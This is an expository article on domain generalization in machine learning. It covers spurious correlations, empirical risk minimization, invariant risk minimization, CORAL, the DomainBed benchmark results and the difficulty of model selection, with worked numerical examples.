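# Domain generalization: methods for predicting in domains not seen in training

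## What domain generalization asks for

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine learning model on labelled data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source it has never seen. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how ordinary training can fail at this. Suppose somebody trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most cows are on green pasture and most camels are in desert. The network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The link between pasture and cows is called a spurious correlation because it holds in the training pictures but may not hold elsewhere.

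Real systems make the same mistake. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image recognition service. It recognized a cow on an alpine pasture with 99 per cent confidence, but for a cow on a beach its five most confident labels included water and seashore and no animal. To measure the effect, they used camera traps, which stay in one place and fire when something warm or moving passes. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those locations and on photographs from nine new ones. The classifier got 19 per cent of the photographs wrong at the familiar locations and 41 per cent at the new ones, although the species were the same and appeared in similar proportions. Cropping the photographs to the animals removed most of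 the scenery and lowered the error rates to 8 and 20 per cent, which roughly halved the gap.

### The definition, and ordinary training

A domain (also called an environment) is one source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a camera or a drawing style. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) defines the problem as follows. Each domain $d$ has its own probability distribution $P(X^d, Y^d)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The learner receives a labelled dataset from each of $m$ training domains and must produce a predictor $f$ that does well in a test domain, numbered $m+1$. It receives no data from the test domain, not even unlabelled inputs.

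The obvious thing to try is ordinary training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools the examples of all training domains into one set of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and looks for the predictor with the lowest average error:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Researchers often split the predictor into a featurizer, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. ERM adjusts both parts to reduce the same average loss.

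ERM assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution as the pooled ones. Its formula ignores which domain each example came from, which discards useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80 per cent of the cow pictures show pasture and one where 90 per cent do. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and pasture is unstable. Pooling equal numbers of cow pictures from each country hides that difference and leaves only the average of 85 per cent. Relying on the link is still useful if the only aim is a low average error. Even so, more specialized methods seldom beat the ERM baseline.

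### Neighbouring problems

Domain generalization differs from domain adaptation, in which the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the test domain. If a hospital provides unlabelled scans before the model goes into use, the problem is domain adaptation, and the developers can adjust the model to those scans. If the hospital also labels a few scans, the problem becomes transfer learning. An early paper by Krikamol Muandet and colleagues, *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), describes domain generalization as a kind of transfer learning in which knowledge of the target task is unavailable during training.

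Subpopulation shift differs in another way: the groups are all known, and only their proportions change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts from practical applications, put this and domain generalization into one scheme. They treat the training data as a mixture of domains and the test data as another mixture,

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d ,$$

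where the weight $q_d$ is the share of domain $d$. In subpopulation shift every test domain also occurs in training, with a different weight. One WILDS dataset asks for a classifier of toxic online comments that works for comments about each of several demographic groups, some of them rare in the training data. In domain generalization no domain has a positive weight in both mixtures. The distinction can blur in practice. In the WILDS satellite images the test years are new but the regions are not, so a model faces both problems at once.

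In 2021, the Workshop on Distribution Shifts (DistShift) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, subtitled *Connecting Methods and Applications*, invited methods for improving robustness to distribution shifts. Its call listed domain generalization, domain adaptation and subpopulation shifts as relevant settings, but did not name transfer learning. The organizers welcomed approaches such as uncertainty estimation, causal inference and active data collection, including both methods that work across many shifts and methods that use knowledge of one particular kind. They also encouraged authors to evaluate on real-world shifts. They repeated this passage word for word for NeurIPS (2022), then changed the theme for NeurIPS (2023) to foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks.

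### Something has to stay the same

Domain generalization has no solution without some assumption about how the domains relate. In a task with two classes, for example, two possible test domains could have identical inputs but opposite labels. Any predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time in one would be right 10 per cent of the time in the other. Collecting more data from the same training domains would not help, because those data do not show which test domain the predictor will face.

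Every method therefore assumes an invariance, a property that stays the same in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the label depends on its causes in the same way everywhere, though the amount of noise may vary. They exclude arbitrary changes to that dependence because such changes would make prediction impossible. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work that instead assumes the domains resemble each other, perhaps only after a learned transformation, and other work that assumes each test domain is a mixture of the training domains. The paper studies how many randomly sampled domains a learner needs to do well in a random new one.

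An invariance alone may not be enough. *Why Domain Generalization Fail* (2025) adds the condition that the training domains together cover every value of the causal factors. It cites a proof by Ahuja and colleagues that generalization without such overlap is impossible even in a simple linear setting. For example, even if the relation between symptoms and disease were the same in all hospitals, a model could still go wrong on a combination of symptoms that no training hospital recorded. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) also gives sufficient conditions, along with impossibility results showing that some of them are necessary.

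Nobody can test the assumption in advance, because that would require data from the test domain. Researchers can look for violations among the training domains. If 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, the background fails the check. If the figure were 90 per cent in both, the check might not distinguish the background from the shape of the animal, and only images of cows on the beach would expose the error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that ERM also relies on an untestable assumption, that training and test data share a distribution. They compare a domain generalization method to a scientific theory such as Newton's gravitation, which nobody can prove but new evidence could refute.

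### Average error and worst-case error

Doing well in an unseen domain can mean two different things. Write $R^d(f)$ for the expected loss, or risk, of predictor $f$ in domain $d$. If the domains themselves are random draws from some distribution $Q$ (a meta-distribution, since it is a distribution over distributions), a natural goal is the lowest average risk over them:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim Q}\big[R^d(f)\big]$$

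The alternative is to minimize the risk in the worst domain of the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all possible domains:

$$\min_f \; \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; R^d(f)$$

Which model is better can depend on whether the goal is to minimise average or worst-case error. Suppose one model errs on 5 per cent of patients in nine hospitals and on 60 per cent in a tenth, and a second model errs on 15 per cent in all ten. The first has the lower average error across hospitals, at 10.5 per cent against 15, but the second has the lower worst-case error, at 15 per cent against 60.

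In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) criticize both goals. A predictor with a good average can do badly on a large subset of domains, while a predictor built for the worst case tends to be overly cautious because it guards against domains that are unlikely to occur. How cautious it is depends on which domains $\mathcal{D}$ includes. Arjovsky and colleagues, who adopt the worst-case goal, are willing to consider even environments in which the Sun has been switched off. As a compromise, Eastwood and colleagues propose choosing a probability $\alpha$, say 0.9, and minimizing the level of risk that the predictor stays below in at least that share of domains.

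A model's average loss across domains can differ greatly from its loss in a single domain. In their camera-trap measurements, a model trained with ERM and tested on 48 new cameras had a mean loss of 1.31, but the median camera's loss was 0.76 and the worst camera's was 5.25.

### The datasets

Most comparisons in the literature use a few image classification datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected seven of them in DomainBed, their software and benchmark for comparing methods under equal conditions. The sizes below are for the DomainBed versions.

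| Dataset | What the model classifies | What differs between domains | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits, low (0–4) or high (5–9) | How often the colour agrees with the label (3 domains) | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Angle of rotation, from 0 to 75 degrees (6) | 70,000 |
| PACS | Objects and animals, 7 classes | Style: art, cartoon, photo, sketch (4) | 9,991 |
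| VLCS | Photographs, 5 classes | The photo collection the image comes from (4) | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | Everyday objects, 65 classes | Style: art, clip art, product picture, real photo (4) | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals, 10 classes | Location of the camera trap (4) | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Objects, 345 classes | Style: clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, real photo, sketch (6) | 586,575 |

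TerraIncognita comes from the camera traps of Beery and colleagues. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test whether models rely on a spurious correlation. They labelled each digit low or high, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the label for 80 per cent of the images in one training domain and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test domain. A model that uses only colour therefore beats one that uses only shape in both training domains, but does far worse in the test domain.

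Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted in the first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that in the other six datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not the true relation between image and label. For example, a sketch of a horse is still labeled "horse". Colored MNIST is therefore a good test of one idea, but results on it are a poor guide to results on the other six.

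There are reasons to doubt the other datasets too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic photographs to classify cartoons, when a person who wanted a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more useful tasks. WILDS is closer to this, with tumour images from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 cameras. Having more domains also helps in estimating worst-case performance. Eastwood and colleagues observe that with only four or six domains, one can't say much about the rare domains where a model performs worst.

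### Hiding a domain, and choosing a model without it

In held-out-domain evaluation, researchers simulate an unseen domain by leaving one of a dataset's domains out of training and testing on it. On PACS, for example, they train on art, cartoons and photos and test on sketches, then repeat the process until each of the four styles has been the test domain once. The score for the dataset is the average of the four accuracies. Across the seven datasets, each method goes through 31 separate tests.

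The harder part is model selection. The developer must set hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training and then pick one of the checkpoints, or saved states of the network, that training produces. In ordinary machine learning, the developer tries several options and keeps the one that scores best on validation data resembling the test data, but in domain generalization no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to select a model. All three start by splitting every domain at random, with 80 per cent for training and final evaluation and 20 per cent for selection. When sketches are the hidden domain in PACS, for example, the sketches are split in the same way as the other domains.

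- **Training-domain validation.** Train each candidate on the large portions of art, cartoons and photos, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the small portions of the same three styles. This is cheap, but it assumes that sketches resemble the training styles. A model that leans on a spurious correlation will look good, since the correlation holds in the validation data as well.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each setting of the hyperparameters, train three models, each without one of the three training styles, and test each model on the style it missed. Keep the setting with the best average and retrain on all three. This rehearses the real task and assumes that training and test domains are draws from the same meta-distribution. It costs three extra training runs per setting, and each rehearsal model learns from two styles where the final one learns from three.
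- **Oracle selection.** Keep the candidate that scores best on the small portion of the sketches themselves. This breaks the rules of the problem, so it is not a valid way to compare methods, but it gives an idea of what better selection could gain.

Oracle selection needs limits, since anyone with free access to labelled sketches could simply train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one evaluation on the sketches per hyperparameter setting, at the final checkpoint only. The resulting score can be too high because the model was chosen using test data, or too low because the limit leaves fewer models to choose from.

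They also found that some earlier papers did not explain how hyperparameters were chosen, so the tuning may have used the test domain. A new method could then appear better only because of how it was tuned. They propose treating the rule for choosing hyperparameters as part of the method. They regard a method without such a rule as incomplete, because any rule rests on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and making a good assumption of that kind is the whole difficulty of domain generalization.

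## Invariant risk minimization and CORAL

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and CORAL both add a penalty to the ordinary training loss for differences between the training domains. IRM penalizes differences in the relation between the features and the label, while CORAL penalizes differences in the distribution of the features without using the label. Example 1 in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a small regression problem, shows how much this choice matters.

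### A cause and an effect

The task is to predict a number $Y$ from two inputs. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Each $N(0,v)$ is a fresh draw of noise with mean zero and variance $v$. The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other.

Least-squares regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. When $\sigma^2$ is 10, these are 1/11 and 10/11. Nearly all the weight goes to the effect, $X_2$, because it is $Y$ plus a little noise. The mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for the rule $\hat Y = X_1$. In the other domain the weights are 1/21 and 20/21, and ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains gives 1/16 and 15/16. The weight from regression on $X_2$ alone also varies between domains,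 from 0.95 to 0.98. Only regression on $X_1$ alone gives the same weight, 1, in both.

If $X_2$ becomes noise of variance 1, independent of $Y$, in a test domain while $\sigma^2$ stays at 10, the rule with weights 1/11 and 10/11 has an error of about 19.1. The invariant rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, still has an error of 10. The 19.1 consists of 10 from the noise in $Y$, 8.3 from giving $X_1$ too little weight and 0.8 from the noise in $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow domains in which $X_2$ is fixed at a million, where any rule that uses it fails completely. But as long as $X_2$ keeps its original relationship to $Y$, the invariant rule has eleven times the error of the other one.

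### The IRM objective

IRM looks for a featurizer $\Phi$ for which one and the same classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training domain. If several featurizers qualify, it takes the one with the lowest total error:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{d} R^d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^d(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training domain } d$$

The sum is the ordinary training error. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ on the same features has a lower error than $w$ in any single domain. For the usual losses, this means that the average label for a given feature value must be the same in every domain.

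In the example, a featurizer that outputs only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint. A featurizer that outputs $X_2$, alone or with $X_1$, violates it because the best weights differ between domains. A featurizer that always outputs zero also satisfies the constraint, since every linear classifier does equally well on a constant zero, but the error term rules it out because its predictions are poor.

This is a two-level problem: checking the constraint for one featurizer already means solving a training problem in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

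$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{d} \Big[ R^d(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^d(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction, and the classifier is a single number $w$, fixed at 1. The first term is the error in domain $d$. The gradient in the second term measures how fast that error changes as all the predictions are scaled up or down. It is zero if 1 is the best scale in that domain. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to error, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

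Fixing the classifier at 1 restricts the model less than it seems to, because the featurizer can do any scaling the classifier would have done. Halving the features and doubling the classifier's weight, for example, leaves every prediction unchanged. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that testing this one number finds the same invariant rules as testing a vector of weights. A free classifier would also let training reduce the penalty almost to zero, without changing any prediction, by shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier.

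For the pooled rule with weights 1/16 and 15/16, the gradient used in the IRMv1 penalty is about +0.59 in the domain where $\sigma^2$ is 10 and −0.59 in the other. Scaling the predictions down would therefore reduce the error in the first domain, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM produces this rule. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of 0.69. Only two linear rules have zero penalty, $\hat Y = X_1$ and $\hat Y = 0$, and the first has half the error of the second.

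Even here $\lambda$ matters a lot. The pooled rule's errors in the two domains add up to 1.9 and those of the invariant rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, add up to 30, so the invariant rule has the better total score only when $\lambda$ is above about 41.

Arjovsky and colleagues reject an apparently simpler penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain. When the featurizer passes on $X_1$ and a very faint copy of $X_2$, the best classifier multiplies the faint copy by a huge number to restore it, so this penalty grows extremely large just before $X_2$ disappears. The gradient penalty instead falls smoothly to zero, but it can still have several separate minima, so the result may depend on where training starts.

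### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues then tried IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where in training colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, but in the test domain colour is wrong 90 per cent of the time. They trained small neural networks ten times with each method and averaged the accuracies.

| Model | Training domains (%) | Test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
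| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relied mostly on colour, so its accuracy fell well below chance when the link between colour and label reversed. IRM's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test domain, within about six points of a network trained without colour.

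However, IRM's advantage depends on how its hyperparameters are chosen. In the first version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each of the three Colored MNIST domains in turn as the test domain. With oracle selection, which uses data from the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2 per cent accuracy and ERM 58.5. With training-domain validation, the two were about level, at 51.8 and 52.0. Some settings of IRMv1 can produce a model that largely ignores colour, but a developer would have to find them without test data.

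### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the features of two domains by their covariance matrices. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss for domains $A$ and $B$ as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\| C_A - C_B \|^2$$

In this formula $d$ is the number of features, $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two covariance matrices, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries of their difference. Suppose the featurizer in Example 1 passes on both inputs unchanged. The matrices for the two training domains are then

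$$C_A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 10 & 21 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_B = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 20 \\ 20 & 41 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries differ by 10, 10, 10 and 20. The squared differences add up to 700, and dividing by $4 \times 2^2 = 16$ gives a loss of 43.75.

Sun and Saenko designed the method for domain adaptation, to align the training data with unlabelled test inputs. They added a weighted CORAL loss to the classification loss on the labelled data. Without the classification loss, a network could bring the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point. They tested the method on photographs of office objects in 31 classes from three sources, training on one source and testing on another. Average accuracy over the six combinations was 72.1 per cent, against 70.1 for the same kind of network without adaptation.

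Domain generalization provides no test inputs to align, so DomainBed applies the penalty to each pair of training domains (three pairs for art, cartoons and photos) and averages the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz match the means of the features as well as their covariances. *algorithms/deepCORAL.py*, a file from another benchmark's code, also matches both, adding the average squared difference between the means to the average squared difference between the covariances. The hope is that features that are similar across the training domains will also be similar in the test domain.

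Example 1 shows how CORAL can go wrong. The featurizer should pass on only $X_1$, but then the variances are 10 and 20 and the CORAL loss is $10^2/4 = 25$. The method penalizes the causal feature because it varies more in one domain than in the other. Every nonzero linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a different variance in the two domains, so the only linear feature with no penalty is a constant zero.

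Colored MNIST has the opposite problem. About half the images in each domain are red, so a featurizer that keeps only the colour produces features with the same mean and variance in every domain. CORAL therefore doesn't penalize this featurizer, even though the model should ignore colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a related problem with methods that match the whole distribution of features across domains. Suppose 50 per cent of patients have a disease in one hospital and 90 per cent in another. If the features are matched, the model must predict the disease equally often in both. A model that predicts it for half the patients in each hospital will be wrong about at least 40 per cent of patients in the second. Matching makes more sense when the domains have similar content but the images look different, as with photographs from different cameras.

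### How many domains IRM needs

IRM targets the more relevant invariance, but its constraint covers only the training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes when that is enough. In the paper's model, each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. The learner sees a mixture of the two. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each training domain, so any failure is due to the objective.

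When the mixture is linear, IRM needs more training domains than there are environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features will look invariant. For example, suppose two training hospitals record the same two measurements, which are equally noisy. The first measurement indicates the disease only in hospital 1, and the second indicates it equally well but only in hospital 2. Their sum is equally informative in both hospitals, so it passes IRM's test but could mislead badly in a new hospital where both links are reversed. A third training hospital in which both measurements indicate the disease would show that the sum is not invariant, because the sum would be more informative there.

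Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that such a solution has a lower training error than the invariant one, so minimizing the IRM objective favors it. The required number of training domains is hard to reach with images, which may contain many environmental features, while the DomainBed datasets have between two and five training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues had a similar result, in which the number of domains sufficient for IRM grows with the number of inputs. They called it pessimistic because two domains had often been enough in their experiments. However, Example 1 and Colored MNIST each have two training domains and only one unstable feature, which makes them easy cases under this requirement.

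With nonlinear features, even a large number of training domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, the regions they draw around the training data can leave out fewer than one point in ten trillion. The predictor looks perfectly invariant inside these regions, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. But if a test domain is far enough from the training domains, nearly all of its data fall outside the regions. If the links between environmental features and labels are also reversed in that domain, the predictor can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time.

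This proof shows that a bad solution can score well on the objective, but not that training a real network would produce it. A low IRM penalty therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on a domain unlike those in training, which is the case IRM was meant for.

### Missing the invariance with unlimited data

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) object to the step from IRM to IRMv1, using an example with two input bits. The bits and the label each take the value +1 or −1. Suppose the first bit disagrees with the label 10 per cent of the time in every domain, and the second disagrees 20 per cent of the time in one training domain, 30 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test domain. The invariant rule uses only the first bit and predicts 0.8 times its value.

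A rule that predicts 0.96 times the first bit when the two bits agree, and 0.29 times the first bit when they disagree, uses the second bit but still has an IRMv1 penalty of zero (apart from rounding). The penalty stays zero however often the second bit disagrees with the label, so more domains of this kind would not reveal the problem. If the loss is half the squared error, this rule has an average training loss of 0.17, and the invariant rule has 0.18. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ therefore selects the first rule, which does worse in the test domain. There, that rule's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant rule.

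IRMv1 accepts the rule because it only tests whether scaling all the predictions together would help. Here the predictions are overconfident for some inputs and underconfident for others, and these errors cancel out in every domain. The original two-level objective, with no limit on the form of the classifier, would reject the rule. When the bits agree, the average label is 0.95 times their value in one training domain and 0.91 times in the other, and an unrestricted classifier could adjust for that.

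### A reply from one of IRM's authors

David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM and DomainBed papers, grants in *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026) that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM was limited. The article cites both theoretical critiques and DomainBed, where neither IRM nor CORAL beat ERM by more than a point on average. It attributes much of the shortfall to the labels. A label such as "cow" carries only a few bits of information, and many different rules, some based on the animal and some on the background, produce the same labels. The article also mentions that the two-level problem is hard to solve, which led to approximations such as IRMv1.

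Lopez-Paz suggests that language models offer a way around this because their answers are long and can include the reasoning. In the proposed procedure, the prompt is the domain. The model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each of them, and then extracts what the answers have in common. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, it might answer as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, it should decline to answer. The written reasoning could also expose a spurious correlation directly, as when a model calls a bird a waterbird only because there is water in the picture.

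This is a sketch without experiments, and Lopez-Paz points out several weaknesses. The answers all come from one model, so they may share errors from its training data, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The explanation for IRM's record also seems incomplete. In the two-bit example, IRMv1 picks the wrong rule even with the exact probabilities for every training domain, so the fault there is in the penalty. Richer outputs might help, but they would also need a better test of invariance.

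### IRM on text

IRM does have recent successes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compared IRMv1 with ERM on book reviews, news articles and film plots, adding three types of spurious correlation to each dataset. The first type came from inserted words that matched the label 70 per cent of the time in one training domain, 90 per cent in the other and never in the test domain. The other two came from a hidden common cause and a biased selection of examples. IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM in the test domain for all nine combinations of dataset and type of correlation, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With inserted words in the book reviews, for instance, accuracy was 67.2 per cent for IRMv1 and 11.7 per cent for ERM.

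They also used the naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the one typical of the profession in 99 per cent of biographies in one training domain and 80 per cent in the other, then reversed the correlation completely in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43 per cent with ERM and 79 per cent with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, which give a model fewer other cues to tell them apart.

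A test with film reviews was less favourable to IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With a strong penalty ($\lambda = 100$), IRM's accuracy on reviews with a misleading name was 67.1 per cent, against 57.4 for ERM, but its accuracy over all the test reviews fell from 73.9 to 70.4 per cent. A weaker penalty ($\lambda = 10$) raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5 per cent, but left the model more sensitive to the names.

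These experiments suit IRM well. The researchers knew which correlation was spurious, made its strength differ between the training domains and reversed it in the test. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which avoids the nonlinear featurizers that worry Rosenfeld and colleagues. IRM has done less well on domains that weren't designed to suit it. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM helped little when the domains were ordinary genres of text and more when researchers built them around a known bias.

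Choosing between ERM and IRM remains a problem even in the favourable cases. In all nine combinations, ERM was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate than IRM on validation data resembling the training data, so a developer relying on training-domain validation would have picked ERM every time.

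## Whether these methods beat ordinary training

Early papers on domain generalization differed in their networks and datasets as well as in their tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 methods, including ERM, IRM and CORAL, under equal conditions on the seven DomainBed datasets. For each method and each hidden domain they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total they trained 58,000 models. (In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had released a first version with nine methods and 45,900 networks, and some of its figures differ slightly from the later ones.)

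Except on the two MNIST datasets, every method fine-tuned the same network, a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Every method also used the same random crops, flips and colour changes on the training images.

### The DomainBed results

These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
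|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Best of the other 11 methods | 67.2 | 64.0 | 69.0 |
| Worst of the other 11 methods | 63.3 | 60.6 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point, whichever selection method they use. Their figures support this for training-domain validation, where CORAL leads by 0.9 points, and for oracle selection, where it leads by 0.5. But with leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL leads by 1.8 points. Almost two thirds of that lead comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita, where CORAL's scores varied most between repetitions. On the other five datasets, its average lead is 0.9 points.

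Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant in a t-test at the 5 per cent level. With only three repetitions, such a test has little power and could miss a small advantage. CORAL's lead on OfficeHome, for instance, looks fairly solid, since it was between 2.0 and 2.8 points with all three selection methods and the standard errors were at most 0.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

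IRM's lower average comes mostly from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where it scored 33.9 per cent against ERM's 40.9 with training-domain validation. On the other six datasets, it was about a quarter of a percentage point behind on average.

ERM also did well against results from earlier papers. On Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome it averaged 81.9 per cent, while the best published competitor for each dataset averaged 81.6. The comparison somewhat favours ERM, since some earlier papers used a smaller network. On PACS, the best competitor was still 2.3 points ahead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result does not refute the earlier work, because some competing methods might beat ERM if they had stronger implementations.

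### How much model selection matters

Colored MNIST is the dataset on which IRM should do best. Averaged over its three domains, the accuracies were:

| Selection method | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Oracle selection | 57.8 | 67.7 |

As in the first version of the study, IRM is about level with ERM under training-domain validation and far ahead under oracle selection.

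Leave-one-domain-out validation does worst of the three because of how the dataset is designed. Suppose the hidden domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time, so the two training domains are those where it agrees 90 and 10 per cent of the time. Each validation run trains on one of these and tests on the other, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. A network that has learned to use colour gets about 10 per cent right, while one that has learned nothing gets 50. The procedure can therefore favour hyperparameters with which the network hardly learns.

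Oracle selection also raises ERM's average over the seven datasets from 66.6 to 68.7 per cent. This is a bigger gain than any of the 13 other methods achieved over ERM with training-domain validation, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take it as a sign that better selection rules could help. How a method compares with ERM also varies widely between datasets. With oracle selection, IRM beats ERM by 9.9 points on Colored MNIST but trails it by 13.3 points on DomainNet, and its overall average is lower than ERM's.

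Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that many methods brought no substantial improvement over ERM in their setting, and they leave readers to judge how relevant that setting is. Nobody can prove that a method never beats ERM, because someone could always try another dataset, network or range of hyperparameters.

### Why ERM is hard to beat

Part of the explanation is that many of the methods, including IRM and CORAL, are identical to ERM when their penalty weight is zero. Training-domain validation tends to choose a very small weight when the penalty lowers accuracy on the training domains. A score close to ERM's may therefore mean that tuning made the penalty too small to matter, and it is weak evidence of how a stronger penalty would have performed.

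The benchmarks also favour ERM. On many of them, if researchers plot many models' accuracy in the test domain against their accuracy on new examples from the training domains, the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Anything that raises accuracy in the training domains, as ERM is designed to do, then tends to raise accuracy in the test domain too.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks with this pattern cannot show whether a model relies on spurious correlations, because the correlations in them may change between domains, but not enough to hurt a model that uses them. As an example of a spurious correlation, Stanford HAI's article about this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), describes a model that learned to detect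 collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis.

A hypothetical example shows how a benchmark could miss this. Suppose half the X-rays show a collapsed lung, and in the training hospitals a tube is visible in 80 per cent of those and in 5 per cent of the others. A model that looks only for the tube is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Another model looks only at the lung and is right 80 per cent of the time everywhere. In a new hospital where 70 per cent of the collapsed lungs have a tube, the tube model is still more accurate, at 82.5 per cent. A benchmark built from this hospital would therefore favour the wrong model, even though the correlation between tubes and collapsed lungs is weaker there. In an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, the tube model would be right only half the time.

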